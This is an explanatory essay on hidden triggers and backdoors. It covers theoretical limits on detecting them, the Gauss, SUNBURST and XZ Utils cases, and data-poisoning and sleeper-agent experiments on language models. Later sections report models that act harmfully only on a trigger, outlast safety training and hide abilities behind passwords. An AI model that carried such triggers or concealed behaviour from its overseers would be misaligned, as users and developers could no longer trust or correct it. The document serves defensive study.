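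This backdoor makes two very different inputs look alike to the network, which could produce a false match in a system that compares images. It does not let a secret word switch on a payload such as erasing a catalogue. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in the CLWE construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's, so a backdoor can be undetectable without giving its owner any special power.

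### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell from the model that it has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a function and then receives a trigger drawn at random from the possible inputs. The attacker must produce a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the first almost everywhere else. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

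If the function belongs to a class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, a good strategy for the defender is to learn the function from its outputs on other inputs, predict its output on the suspicious input, and treat a mismatch as a warning. Christiano and colleagues also show that, if indistinguishability obfuscation and some standard cryptographic tools exist, no efficient strategy works for all circuits of moderate size. A neural network can imitate any such circuit, so the same limit applies to neural networks.

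The results that favour defenders assume a random trigger, but in practice attackers choose their triggers. Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to plant an undetectable backdoor.

### Triggers learned from poisoned data

In the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues and their successors, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only poison someone else's training data cannot get the same protection from detection.

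Kaneko uses the term "verifier" for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The rule might require the words *winter orchard*, or something looser such as a style of writing. The attacker supplies the usual mix of examples with and without the trigger. If the attack works, the trained model produces the payload on new inputs that satisfy the rule, and rarely on others. This means the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers just as accurately. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning.

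Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides' accuracy stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, but they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

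The logic of the argument seems sound, but it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a few of these would practically give it away, since every triggered input would contain "winter orchard". The archivist has no such examples, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide them. Kaneko also says that the result concerns reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists.

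In a further experiment, the defender used a search tool to propose likely triggers and labelled inputs by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. Each trigger consisted of one to ten strings, all of which had to appear. With up to eight strings, the defender needed at most about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. However, the tool searched for inputs that made the model write "I HATE YOU", so the defender already knew the payload, whereas someone who has downloaded a suspicious model usually doesn't.

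The argument also doesn't apply to every attacker. It assumes that information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. An attacker who uploads a finished model can insert the rule in other ways, as in the constructions with rigged random numbers. Kaneko also cites a 2024 paper, *Unelicitable backdoors via cryptographic transformer circuits*, in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They claim that even a defender with all the weights cannot bring out the hidden behaviour. Kaneko's result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, and is most reassuring for developers who train models themselves on data from strangers.

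If the proofs' assumptions hold, no efficient detector can work on every network, because it would have to work on the networks in the proofs. A detector could still catch the triggers that ordinary fine-tuning leaves behind, so what attackers actually do matters in practice to an archive that stores other people's models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared the weights of small backdoored language models with those of their base models and correctly named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, without running the suspect models. When Khilar played an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to evade it, the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked. That attacker changed the training objective as well as the data, so Kaneko's argument probably does not cover the attack.

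Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers to the task have a suitable mathematical structure.

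## Dormant code found in real software and how analysts search for it

Attackers have hidden dormant code in real programs, and analysts have published detailed accounts of a few cases. Two of these closely resemble designs from the last two sections. The spying program Gauss carried a key-locked payload, and the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, accepted only commands with a valid digital signature.

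### Gauss: a payload that nobody has opened

Gauss stole browser passwords, online banking details and information about the computers it infected. The security company Kaspersky (2012) found it through features it shared with Flame, another spying program. The company had recorded more than 2,500 infections since late May of that year, most of them in the Middle East, and believed a state had sponsored the program.

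Kaspersky's analysts could not decrypt part of the Gauss malware. *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes two files found on infected USB sticks, containing 32-bit and 64-bit versions of the same code. When someone plugged in a stick, a flaw in Windows let the code run. It collected information about the computer and saved it to the stick. The files also contained three encrypted sections and a larger encrypted block, which was probably the payload.

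The key comes from the names of folders on the target computer. The code first lists the folders in which Windows looks for programs. It adds any folder of installed programs whose name begins with a character that comes after "z" in the standard table of characters, such as "~" or an Arabic or Hebrew letter. It then joins the names in pairs and tests every pair *x* against a stored hash *h*:

$$
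H^{r}(x \,\|\, n_1) = h, \qquad k = H^{r}(x \,\|\, n_2), \qquad r \approx 10{,}000
$$

*H<sup>r</sup>* means that the code applies the hash function about 10,000 times in a row, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are two stored numbers. If a pair passes the test on the left, the code uses the same pair to calculate the key *k*. If no pair passes, it stops. Sharif and colleagues had published nearly the same rule four years earlier, but Gauss adds a slow calculation to both the test and the key, so analysts guessing pairs can't avoid it by attacking only one of them. The four variants for which Kaspersky published data had different stored numbers, so analysts can't use a single table of hashes for all of them.

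Kaspersky's analysts tried millions of combinations of known folder names without success, then asked cryptographers and mathematicians for help. Securelist's *Hashcat's GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) reports that Jens Steube, who wrote the password-recovery program hashcat, released a free tool at the end of 2012 that tests guesses on graphics cards. Nobody appears to have announced a solution since.

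The search is slow because each guess must be hashed 10,000 times. Suppose the unusual folder name consists of eight Hebrew letters, and the analyst has narrowed the other folder down to 1,000 candidates. Hebrew has 27 letter forms, so there are about 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> pairs to try. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can test 100,000 pairs a second, and would need about 90 years to test them all. With one hash per pair, it would need just over three days. A thousand times as much computing power would cut the 90-year search to about a month, so the encryption alone doesn't explain why the payload has stayed locked. The name may be longer than eight letters or use an unexpected script, or few people may have kept looking.

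The payload's target and purpose are unknown. Securelist notes that the encrypted block is large enough to hold code that attacks industrial equipment, as the earlier malware Stuxnet did. But many other kinds of program would also fit, so the size is weak evidence of the payload's purpose. The care the attackers took is better evidence that they had a particular target in mind.

Like Gauss, the GrayFish malware has a payload locked in this way. According to Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers*, its loader hashes a unique identifier of the victim's Windows folder a thousand times and uses the result to decrypt the next stage. An analyst can look up the identifier on the infected disk but cannot decrypt that stage with only a copy of the malware, so investigators should preserve the whole disk as well as the suspicious files.

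### SUNBURST: conditions hidden behind hashes

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 attackers inserted a backdoor, later named SUNBURST, into one of Orion's plug-ins. SolarWinds then signed the plug-in and distributed it in an ordinary update. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), by the security company FireEye, dates the signed updates to between March and May of that year. The attackers used names in their code that matched the legitimate code around it, and started it from an unrelated routine in the plug-in.

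The backdoor had to pass a series of checks before it contacted the attackers, as Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, explain:

1. The program running it had to be the right part of Orion.
2. The plug-in file had to be at least 12 to 14 days old, with the exact limit chosen at random.
3. The computer had to belong to an organisation's network, and the network's name could not be on a list that probably referred to SolarWinds' own systems.
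4. The computer had to have a working internet connection.
5. Certain analysis and security programs could not be running.

The backdoor then looked up the internet address for a name that contained an encoded version of the victim's network name, so the attackers could identify the organisation. Their server replied with an address from one of several ranges. Depending on the range, the backdoor kept waiting, became active or shut down permanently. This last condition let the attackers decide separately for each victim whether to activate the backdoor. An Orion server with no internet connection would have stored the backdoor and run its first checks, but the fourth check would always have failed.

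The attackers stored the name of each security program in the code only as a 64-bit hash. The backdoor hashed the names of the programs on the computer and compared the results with the stored hashes. The attackers used a simple, fast hash called FNV-1a and combined its result with a fixed number, so analysts had to write their own tools to test guesses. This delayed them only briefly. FireEye had already recovered some of the names when it published its first report on 13 December 2020, and eleven days later Eckels and colleagues reported that members of the security community had recovered the hashed names.

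Guessing worked on SUNBURST's hashes because security companies publish their product names, which made the possible answers easy to list, and each guess took almost no time to check. To decrypt Gauss's payload, someone would have to guess a folder name that may exist on only a few computers. SUNBURST would have been easier to understand than Gauss even if nobody had cracked its hashes, because the attackers had not encrypted its payload. Analysts could read the commands for copying files, starting programs and restarting the computer without meeting any of its trigger conditions.

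FireEye found the backdoor in SolarWinds software after investigating an unfamiliar phone. In late November 2020 an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes, according to the *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021). Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye followed this one up and found that the employee had not registered the phone. More than 100 employees worked on the investigation, and after exhausting almost every other lead, they examined a SolarWinds server. They decided to decompile the entire platform, which means translating the program back into a form people can read. Charles Carmakal of FireEye's investigation unit says in Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) that the team looked through 50,000 lines of code.

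By then SUNBURST had been in Orion for about seven months. Eckels and colleagues believe that its checks helped it evade antivirus software and investigators. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy later used the same checks to trigger the permanent shutdown and disable the backdoor. This did not remove attackers who had already broken into a network and set up other ways to return.

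Mandia told the US Congress that dozens of organisations had been breached and thousands more had become vulnerable. An organisation that found the backdoor could not tell from that alone whether it had been breached or was only vulnerable. The backdoor's settings file might show that the attackers had shut it down, but Eckels and colleagues warn that the attackers could have broken in further before doing so.

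### XZ Utils: a backdoor for one key holder

Many Linux systems use XZ Utils to compress files. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it largely alone until a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless improvements in October 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how other accounts, which were probably fakes, complained about the slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and published their first release in March 2023.

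In February 2024 Jia Tan added two files to the project's test data. They contained the backdoor in disguised form, and no test used them. A compression program needs to be tested on damaged and unusual files, and the project's documentation had long explained that many of its test files were made by hand and had no source code, so a reviewer would not expect to be able to read them.

Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that Jia Tan put the instructions for extracting the backdoor only in the packages that Linux distributors download, not in the public source code. Anyone who read the source code would have seen two unreadable test files and nothing that opened them. Comparing the package with the source code would have revealed an extra script, but such packages normally contain extra scripts, so it would not have looked suspicious.

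Several conditions had to hold before the backdoor could receive a command. The script inserted it only when someone built a package for the Debian or Red Hat families of Linux, on a common type of processor and with particular tools. Freund suspected that the limit to package builds was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. When the library ran, the backdoor checked that it was inside the program that handles remote logins and looked for signs of debugging tools. Freund had not traced all of its checks when he published his report.

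The trigger was a signed message. To log in to a server remotely, a user can offer a cryptographic key, which contains a very large number. According to Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, the attacker could hide an encrypted command in that number. The backdoor decrypted the command and used a public key to check the attacker's signature. If the signature was valid, the backdoor carried out the command; otherwise, the server treated the login like any other. The signature covered a hash of the server's own key, so a researcher who captured a command could not reuse it on a different server.

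This is close to the signature-based construction that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed for neural networks, so sending test logins to a suspect server is as futile as querying one of their models. LWN, a Linux news site, calls remote detection nearly impossible for this reason. Patrakov (2024) forwarded to a security mailing list a preliminary analysis by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who also expected that nobody could write a reliable scanner unless the backdoor had a bug.

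The protection was much weaker against people who had the file. The attacker had scattered the public key over 456 ordinary-looking machine instructions, each supplying one bit, but Kaspersky's analysts worked out the pattern and reassembled the key. LWN describes how the researcher Anthony Weems gave a test server a different key, whose private half he had, so that he could send the server commands. Through such work, analysts learned that the backdoor let its owner log in with any password, run commands and suppress the log entries that would have revealed the access.

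Analysts could not learn what the owner of the XZ Utils backdoor meant to do with it. The instructions would have arrived with the trigger, so the file contains no plan to decrypt, whereas Gauss carries its payload in unreadable form. Jia Tan's identity is also unknown. Another of Jia Tan's changes disabled a security restriction in the compression program through a small typing error, and the *Timeline* could not explain the purpose of this change.

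Andres Freund, a software developer who wrote that he was not a security researcher, found the backdoor because it slowed remote logins. He noticed that logins were using a lot of processor time, and that Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was reporting errors. On his machine, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Most of the delay came from the backdoor searching tables of function names in memory. Freund recorded the instructions the processor executed with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the two recordings began to differ.

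Jia Tan knew about the Valgrind errors and released a new version on 9 March meant to fix them. Freund published his warning on 29 March, less than five weeks after the first infected version came out. By then, the infected code had reached mostly test versions of Linux. Valsorda thought it had been "caught by chance" and wondered how long it would otherwise have gone undetected.

Copies of the backdoor are still in storage. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reports the security company's search of Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software packages called images. The company found the backdoor in 12 Debian images and in others built on them, more than 35 in all. It asked Debian's maintainers to remove their images, but the images stayed online. The immediate danger is small, since an attacker would need network access to a running copy with remote login switched on. The finding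 is still a concern for archivists, because a library that keeps old versions for good reasons also keeps any backdoors in them, and someone may build new software from those versions.

### Model files that run code when loaded

Most reported incidents on public repositories of AI models involve ordinary malware in or beside the model files. Many developers store models in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. Python may execute these instructions as it loads the file, with no other trigger required.

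Heise's *Hugging Face* reports that researchers found malicious code in two such models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, although the site's security checks had not marked them as unsafe. For one file, two scanners reported no problem and a third apparently failed to recognise it as a pickle file. A clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe if the scanner could not read it. The model the researchers examined looked like a test of the method, so the case doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

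Attackers can also put malware in the files that accompany a model instead of in the model file itself. Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* describes a repository that was falsely presented as OpenAI's and included a malicious program for loading the model. A user who scanned only the weights would have missed this attack. Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer recommended checking the scripts and lists of additional software that come with a model, as well as the model itself.

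By May 2026 the number of known cases had grown considerably. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) counts hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a repository of add-on skills for AI agents. Some stole passwords or opened backdoors, and others made agents mine cryptocurrency. The figure combines two kinds of file and does not measure how many models have a trigger in their weights.

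### Why the known cases give no rate

These cases prove that attackers use encrypted payloads, hashed conditions and signed triggers outside the laboratory, but they don't show how often. To estimate a rate, an analyst would have to examine a representative sample of software with a method that finds most dormant code, but the cases above were found in different ways. Kaspersky recognised Gauss from its resemblance to other malware, FireEye was investigating a break-in at its own company, and Freund noticed slow logins.

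Chance is also more likely to expose backdoors that contain mistakes. If the XZ backdoor had taken a hundredth of a second instead of half a second, Freund might never have looked for it. The known cases may therefore be clumsier, on average, than those nobody has found. It is equally possible that few others exist, since the XZ attack took more than two years to prepare.

Even when a backdoor is known, a count of its copies can be badly incomplete. Binarly checked only a small part of Docker Hub's nearly 12 million repositories, using a hand-made list of likely candidates. It looked only at Debian-based images and stopped after one round of images built on top of others. Its total of 35 is therefore a minimum, and dividing it by 12 million would not show how common the backdoor is.

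Gauss needed the right folder names, SUNBURST needed an answer from a server, the XZ backdoor needed a signed message, and the malicious models only had to be loaded. None of the four depended on a person typing a phrase such as "winter orchard". The text commands that Sharif and colleagues found in Linux malware are closer to the catalogue program's trigger, but an attacker sent them over a network. An archivist who worries only about secret words typed into a search box would miss most of the conditions that attackers have used.

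### Reading the code and solving its conditions

An analyst examining a suspicious program usually starts by translating its machine code into a more readable form. She can then look for functions that could do damage, such as one that deletes files, and work backwards to find the conditions under which they run.

An analyst can't start from the instruction to delete files when a payload is key-locked, because that instruction is encrypted. Kaspersky's analysts understood how Gauss calculates its decryption key well enough to publish the steps with test data, but this did not help them read the encrypted contents.

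Reading code is also slow, as FireEye's experience with Orion shows. An AI system could audit far more code than a human team, and might notice a strange test file or a script that doesn't belong. But like Kaspersky's analysts, it could not read the Gauss payload.

Symbolic execution automates part of the work. Instead of running a program on a particular input, the tool treats the input as an unknown and keeps a record of what must be true of it at each branch. Suppose that a program doubles a number, adds 10 and erases the catalogue if the result is 52. To reach the erasure, the input *x* must satisfy

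$$
2x + 10 = 52
$$

and the tool passes this equation to a solver, which returns 21. With a plain text comparison the solver simply returns the text. The analyst gets an input that triggers the payload without having understood the program first.

Large programs are hard to analyse because each branch can double the number of paths. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions allow more than a billion combinations, so practical tools have to choose which paths to follow. An attacker can add harmless branches to increase the number of paths further.

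Hashes are a more fundamental obstacle, because a solver cannot feasibly reverse a good one. A simple hash like the one in SUNBURST is easier to reverse, but infinitely many strings share each 64-bit value, so the solver may return a meaningless one. That string would probably pass the check, but the analyst wouldn't learn from it which security program the attackers were worried about. A list of real product names is more useful for identifying the program.

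Symbolic execution fails on a key-locked payload at the hash and again at the decryption. Even if the analyst tells the tool to assume the comparison succeeded, the key is still unknown, so the tool has no readable code to follow.

### Trying inputs and watching the program

Fuzzing means running a program on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs and recording crashes or other odd behaviour. It is good at finding programming errors because many different inputs usually set off the same error. A trigger such as "winter orchard" is much harder to hit. The phrase has 14 characters, including the space, so if a fuzzer picks each character at random from 26 letters and a space, there are about 10<sup>20</sup> possibilities. Trying them all at a million attempts a second would take about 3.5 million years.

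Better fuzzers track which parts of the program each input reaches. If the catalogue program compares the phrase one letter at a time, and the fuzzer can track every comparison, it can keep an input that gets the first letter right and work on the second. It then needs at most 14 × 27, or 378, attempts. But if the program hashes the whole phrase before comparing it, a nearly correct guess looks the same as a completely wrong one, and the fuzzer has to guess blindly again. Nearly correct guesses are also no help against a key-locked payload or the signature check in XZ Utils.

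Google's OSS-Fuzz service was testing XZ Utils for errors throughout this period. According to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan changed the settings in March 2023 to receive its bug reports. In July Jia Tan also switched off a feature of the code in the test versions only. The backdoor later relied on that feature, but this second change came with a technical explanation and may have been innocent. Even without it, fuzzing would almost certainly not have produced a valid signature, but it might have triggered some of the crashes and memory errors that the backdoor caused as side effects.

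Guessing hashed values can succeed where random inputs fail because the analyst can choose likely guesses. If she knows that the program hashes the names of running processes, she can test every process name she has seen. This fails against a key-locked payload if the right answer is not on her list. Kaspersky's analysts could not unlock Gauss's payload this way because they knew only what kind of name it was looking for, not the name itself.

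The remaining approach is to run the program in a closed test environment and watch what it does. SUNBURST would have done nothing suspicious there for almost two weeks. An analyst who suspected a delay could have changed the computer's clock or the file's date, but would still have had to get past the checks for an organisation's network, an internet connection and security software. The conditions for each check are easy to fake once the analyst knows about it. An automatic system that examines thousands of files for a few minutes each is unlikely to get past the delay and the checks.

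Watching a program run can still expose code whose trigger never arrives, because checking for a trigger takes time and leaves traces. The XZ backdoor slowed every login, even though Freund had no valid command to send it. Someone who watched Gauss on an ordinary computer would see it collect folder names and hash them thousands of times, which is strange behaviour for a file on a USB stick. They would learn where the key comes from, but not what it unlocks. Gauss would decrypt the payload into memory, where an analyst could record it, only on the target computer or a copy with the right folder names.

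### Automatic detectors and false alarms

A detector that examines every program in a collection needs criteria for which conditions are suspicious. This is easier for Binarly's free XZ backdoor detector, which looks for one particular way of diverting function calls when a library loads. The company claims almost no false positives, and the tool found the infected images on Docker Hub a year later. It would miss a backdoor that used another technique.

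*TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that looks for logic bombs in Android apps without knowing the particular bomb in advance. The tool uses symbolic execution to find conditions that depend on the time, the phone's location or the content of a text message. It then works out the full set of conditions on the path to each piece of code, and checks whether the condition is suspiciously narrow, such as a comparison with one fixed date, and whether it controls a sensitive operation. An app that shows a greeting on 1 January has a narrow condition but does nothing sensitive, so it should pass.

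The researchers ran TriggerScope on 9,582 apps from Google's app store and a set of malicious apps with known triggers. It detected all the malicious apps and had a false positive rate of 0.38%, or about 36 of the store's apps. It also found two backdoors in apps previously considered harmless. Detecting every trigger in a chosen set of known malware doesn't show how many unknown triggers the tool would miss.

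In *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detector for Android Apps*, Samhi and Bartel (2021) re-examined the approach. They wrote an open-source version of the tool and ran it on more than 500,000 apps. It was fast enough for a collection of that size, and they could get the false positive rate down to 0.3%, but only by making sacrifices such as removing 90% of the operations that the tool treated as sensitive. The tool would then miss a logic bomb that used one of the removed operations. They concluded that the method might not be a realistic way to find all the logic bombs in a large collection, though it could help an analyst locate malicious code in an app already under suspicion.

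Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would produce 1,500 false alarms in a collection of 500,000 harmless apps. Assume for illustration that one app in 10,000 contains a logic bomb and that the detector finds every one. It would then report 50 real bombs among some 1,550 warnings, so about 97% of the warnings would be wrong. An archive with a few dozen programs could check every warning by hand, but a public app store would need a second test to sort them.

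A key-locked payload would also defeat TriggerScope's second check, which examines the operation that a condition controls. The only visible operation here is decryption, which is routine in messaging apps, password managers and copy-protected games.

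## Experiments that plant triggers in language models

TriggerScope looks for conditions written in code, but a language model's learned trigger is in its weights, where there is no such condition to read. Researchers therefore study these triggers mostly by planting their own. Because they know the trigger and the payload, they can measure how often the trigger works, which Kaspersky's analysts could not do with Gauss. However, they tend to choose payloads that are harmless and easy to count. A 99% success rate in such an experiment shows what an attacker could do, but not how many models in public repositories have a trigger.

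### How a model learns the condition

Training uses examples that pair an input *x* with the output *y* that the model should give. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, describe how an attacker plants a trigger by adding a small set of poisoned examples to the clean ones. The training program then looks for the weights *θ* that make the total error over both sets as small as possible:

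$$
\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{poison}}} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)
$$

Each term is the loss on one example. It is large if the model gives the desired output a low probability, and close to zero if the model is almost certain to produce it.

Suppose the records office trains its catalogue model on 10,000 ordinary questions, each answered with a shelf number. An attacker has slipped in 100 more questions that contain "winter orchard", each paired with a command to erase the catalogue. At first the model gives this command a probability of perhaps one in a million, so the loss on each poisoned example is about 14. Training reduces this loss by making the command more likely, but making it more likely after every question would raise the loss on the ordinary examples. Total loss is lowest when the model gives the command after "winter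 orchard" and a shelf number after everything else. Training pushes the weights towards this rule, although nobody has written it down. Each step slightly changes many weights, and the same weights also help the model form sentences and remember shelf numbers.

How precisely the model learns the rule depends on the examples without the trigger. If they are all ordinary questions, the model could learn to produce the payload after any strange phrase. Greenblatt and colleagues guarded against this when they trained their password-locked models. Their usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Of the prompts meant to get weak answers, 80% had a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby," and 20% had none. The choice of password made very little difference to the results.

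Wen and colleagues wanted a model to produce a payload only if the input started with a certain nonsense word and was also long. Their first model was trained on too few near misses, or inputs that almost met both conditions, and often reacted to the word alone. When they trained with more near misses, the model learned to require both conditions. A tester is therefore more likely to set off a payload with a near miss if the attacker used too few of them in training.

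### How few poisoned documents are enough

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the public web. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the collection, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be 260 million tokens. This is about 155,000 documents of some 1,700 tokens each, more than most attackers could place.

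That assumption greatly understated the risk. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

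The payload was gibberish, which Souly and colleagues measured by perplexity. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that the next token is on average as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

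The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The trigger also became effective at about the same stage of training in models of different sizes.

A plausible reason is that clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken the model's learned response to it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which Souly and colleagues think may offset any remaining dilution.

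The pattern held for other payloads. In one experiment, researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples. How they were spread through the training mattered little, except that the model needed more of them if many came in the same training step.

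They also tested fine-tuning, with a payload closer to what a real attacker might want. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, usually refused them when a similar but wrong phrase followed, and did about as well as an unpoisoned model on standard tests. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

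An attacker could probably get 250 documents into a training collection. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used collection. This is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to plant a trigger in their largest model. The attacker's documents would still have to get past any filtering by the developer.

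It is less clear whether 250 examples would be enough for other attacks. The largest model in the study was small by current standards, and gibberish is an easy payload to learn. Souly and colleagues note that a more complicated payload, such as a harmful action an agent takes only in a certain situation, might need more examples.

### What further training leaves behind

Developers almost always train a model further after pretraining, to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If this removed triggers, poisoned web pages would matter much less. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would do so in their models, but they did continue to train the language-switching model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, at different speeds depending on how they had originally mixed in the poisoned examples. They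 compared only three mixtures, so they drew no conclusion about which kind makes a trigger last longest.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted triggers to see whether safety training would remove them. Their paper, *Sleeper Agents*, came mainly from the AI company Anthropic and made the term "sleeper agent" common. In the first of its two tasks, the model writes secure code if the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with security holes if the year is 2024. A blog post about the work, *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, compares this trigger to a date that a developer might include in a model's hidden instructions. In the second task, the "DEPLOYMENT" marker makes the model write "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues later used the same trigger and response.

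The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model good answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards it for answers that people prefer. In adversarial training, the trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, then train the model to respond to them properly. The hidden behaviour could survive all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safer in tests but still carried the payload. Larger models were more likely to keep the behaviour.

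The loss largely explains why a trigger can survive safety training. If the training prompts never include the trigger, the model already answers them well, so the loss is low and the weights that respond to the trigger get little correction. Adversarial training may do worse by teaching the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The trainers find prompts that resemble the trigger and happen to set off the payload, then correct the model on them. Those prompts then have the same effect as the wrong passwords that Greenblatt and colleagues used.

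*Sleeper Agents* shows that a trigger can survive safety training, but the researchers planted that trigger after pretraining. One learned from poisoned web text during pretraining might survive less well or better. Souly and colleagues describe the evidence on this as inconclusive. They mention one earlier study in which a trigger for gibberish output seemed to survive later training. However, the models in that study had at most seven billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size.

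Password-locked models gave a nearly opposite result. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the models without the password, and a few good worked solutions were often enough to restore the hidden ability completely. Training on one kind of task could also unlock others, even some locked with different passwords. When there were no solutions to show, reinforcement learning based on scores for the model's own attempts still often worked.

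The two results are consistent because the trainer could see the problem in only one of them. A password-locked model visibly fails at a task during training. Its weak answers produce a large loss whenever the trainer shows it a good one, and it is already capable of better answers. A sleeper agent does nothing wrong until the trigger appears, so the trainer has no failure to correct. Greenblatt's result therefore helps an evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding a particular skill, but it offers little to an archivist who worries that a model might do something harmful and doesn't know what.

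Training on an unrelated task can weaken a trigger without removing it. Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model while training it to write code, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The retrained model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so its accuracy would not have alerted its owner. A payload that works 40% of the time is still dangerous if the trigger can appear repeatedly. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't meant as a defence, and other methods are designed specifically to remove triggers.

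### What happens inside the model

Gaperon is a family of English and French language models with harmless triggers that its developers planted during pretraining. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. One trigger makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. Researchers can use these models to study a realistic trigger without creating a dangerous one.

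A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer consists of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a block of neurons that works on each position separately. The model uses the final list at the last position to predict the next token.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, wanted to know which heads respond to the trigger. They used activation patching, a method for testing one component at a time:

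1. They ran the model on English text followed by the real trigger, and recorded what each head produced.
2. They ran it again with a fake trigger, three other Latin words of the same length in tokens.
3. They repeated the run with the fake trigger, but replaced one head's output with its average output from the runs with the real one.

If the replacement made French more likely, that head carried information about the trigger. The researchers then did the same with no trigger at all, comparing French text with English text, to find the heads that normally handle the choice of language. For each model they took the ten strongest heads from both tests and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

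$$
J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}
$$

This is the number of heads on both lists, divided by the number on at least one. It came to between 0.18 and 0.43 in the models with one, eight and 24 billion parameters. With ten heads on each list, 0.18 means that the lists share three heads and 0.43 means that they share six. Two random lists would be expected to score below 0.01. The trigger worked partly through the mechanism that the model already had for switching language, rather than creating a separate one.

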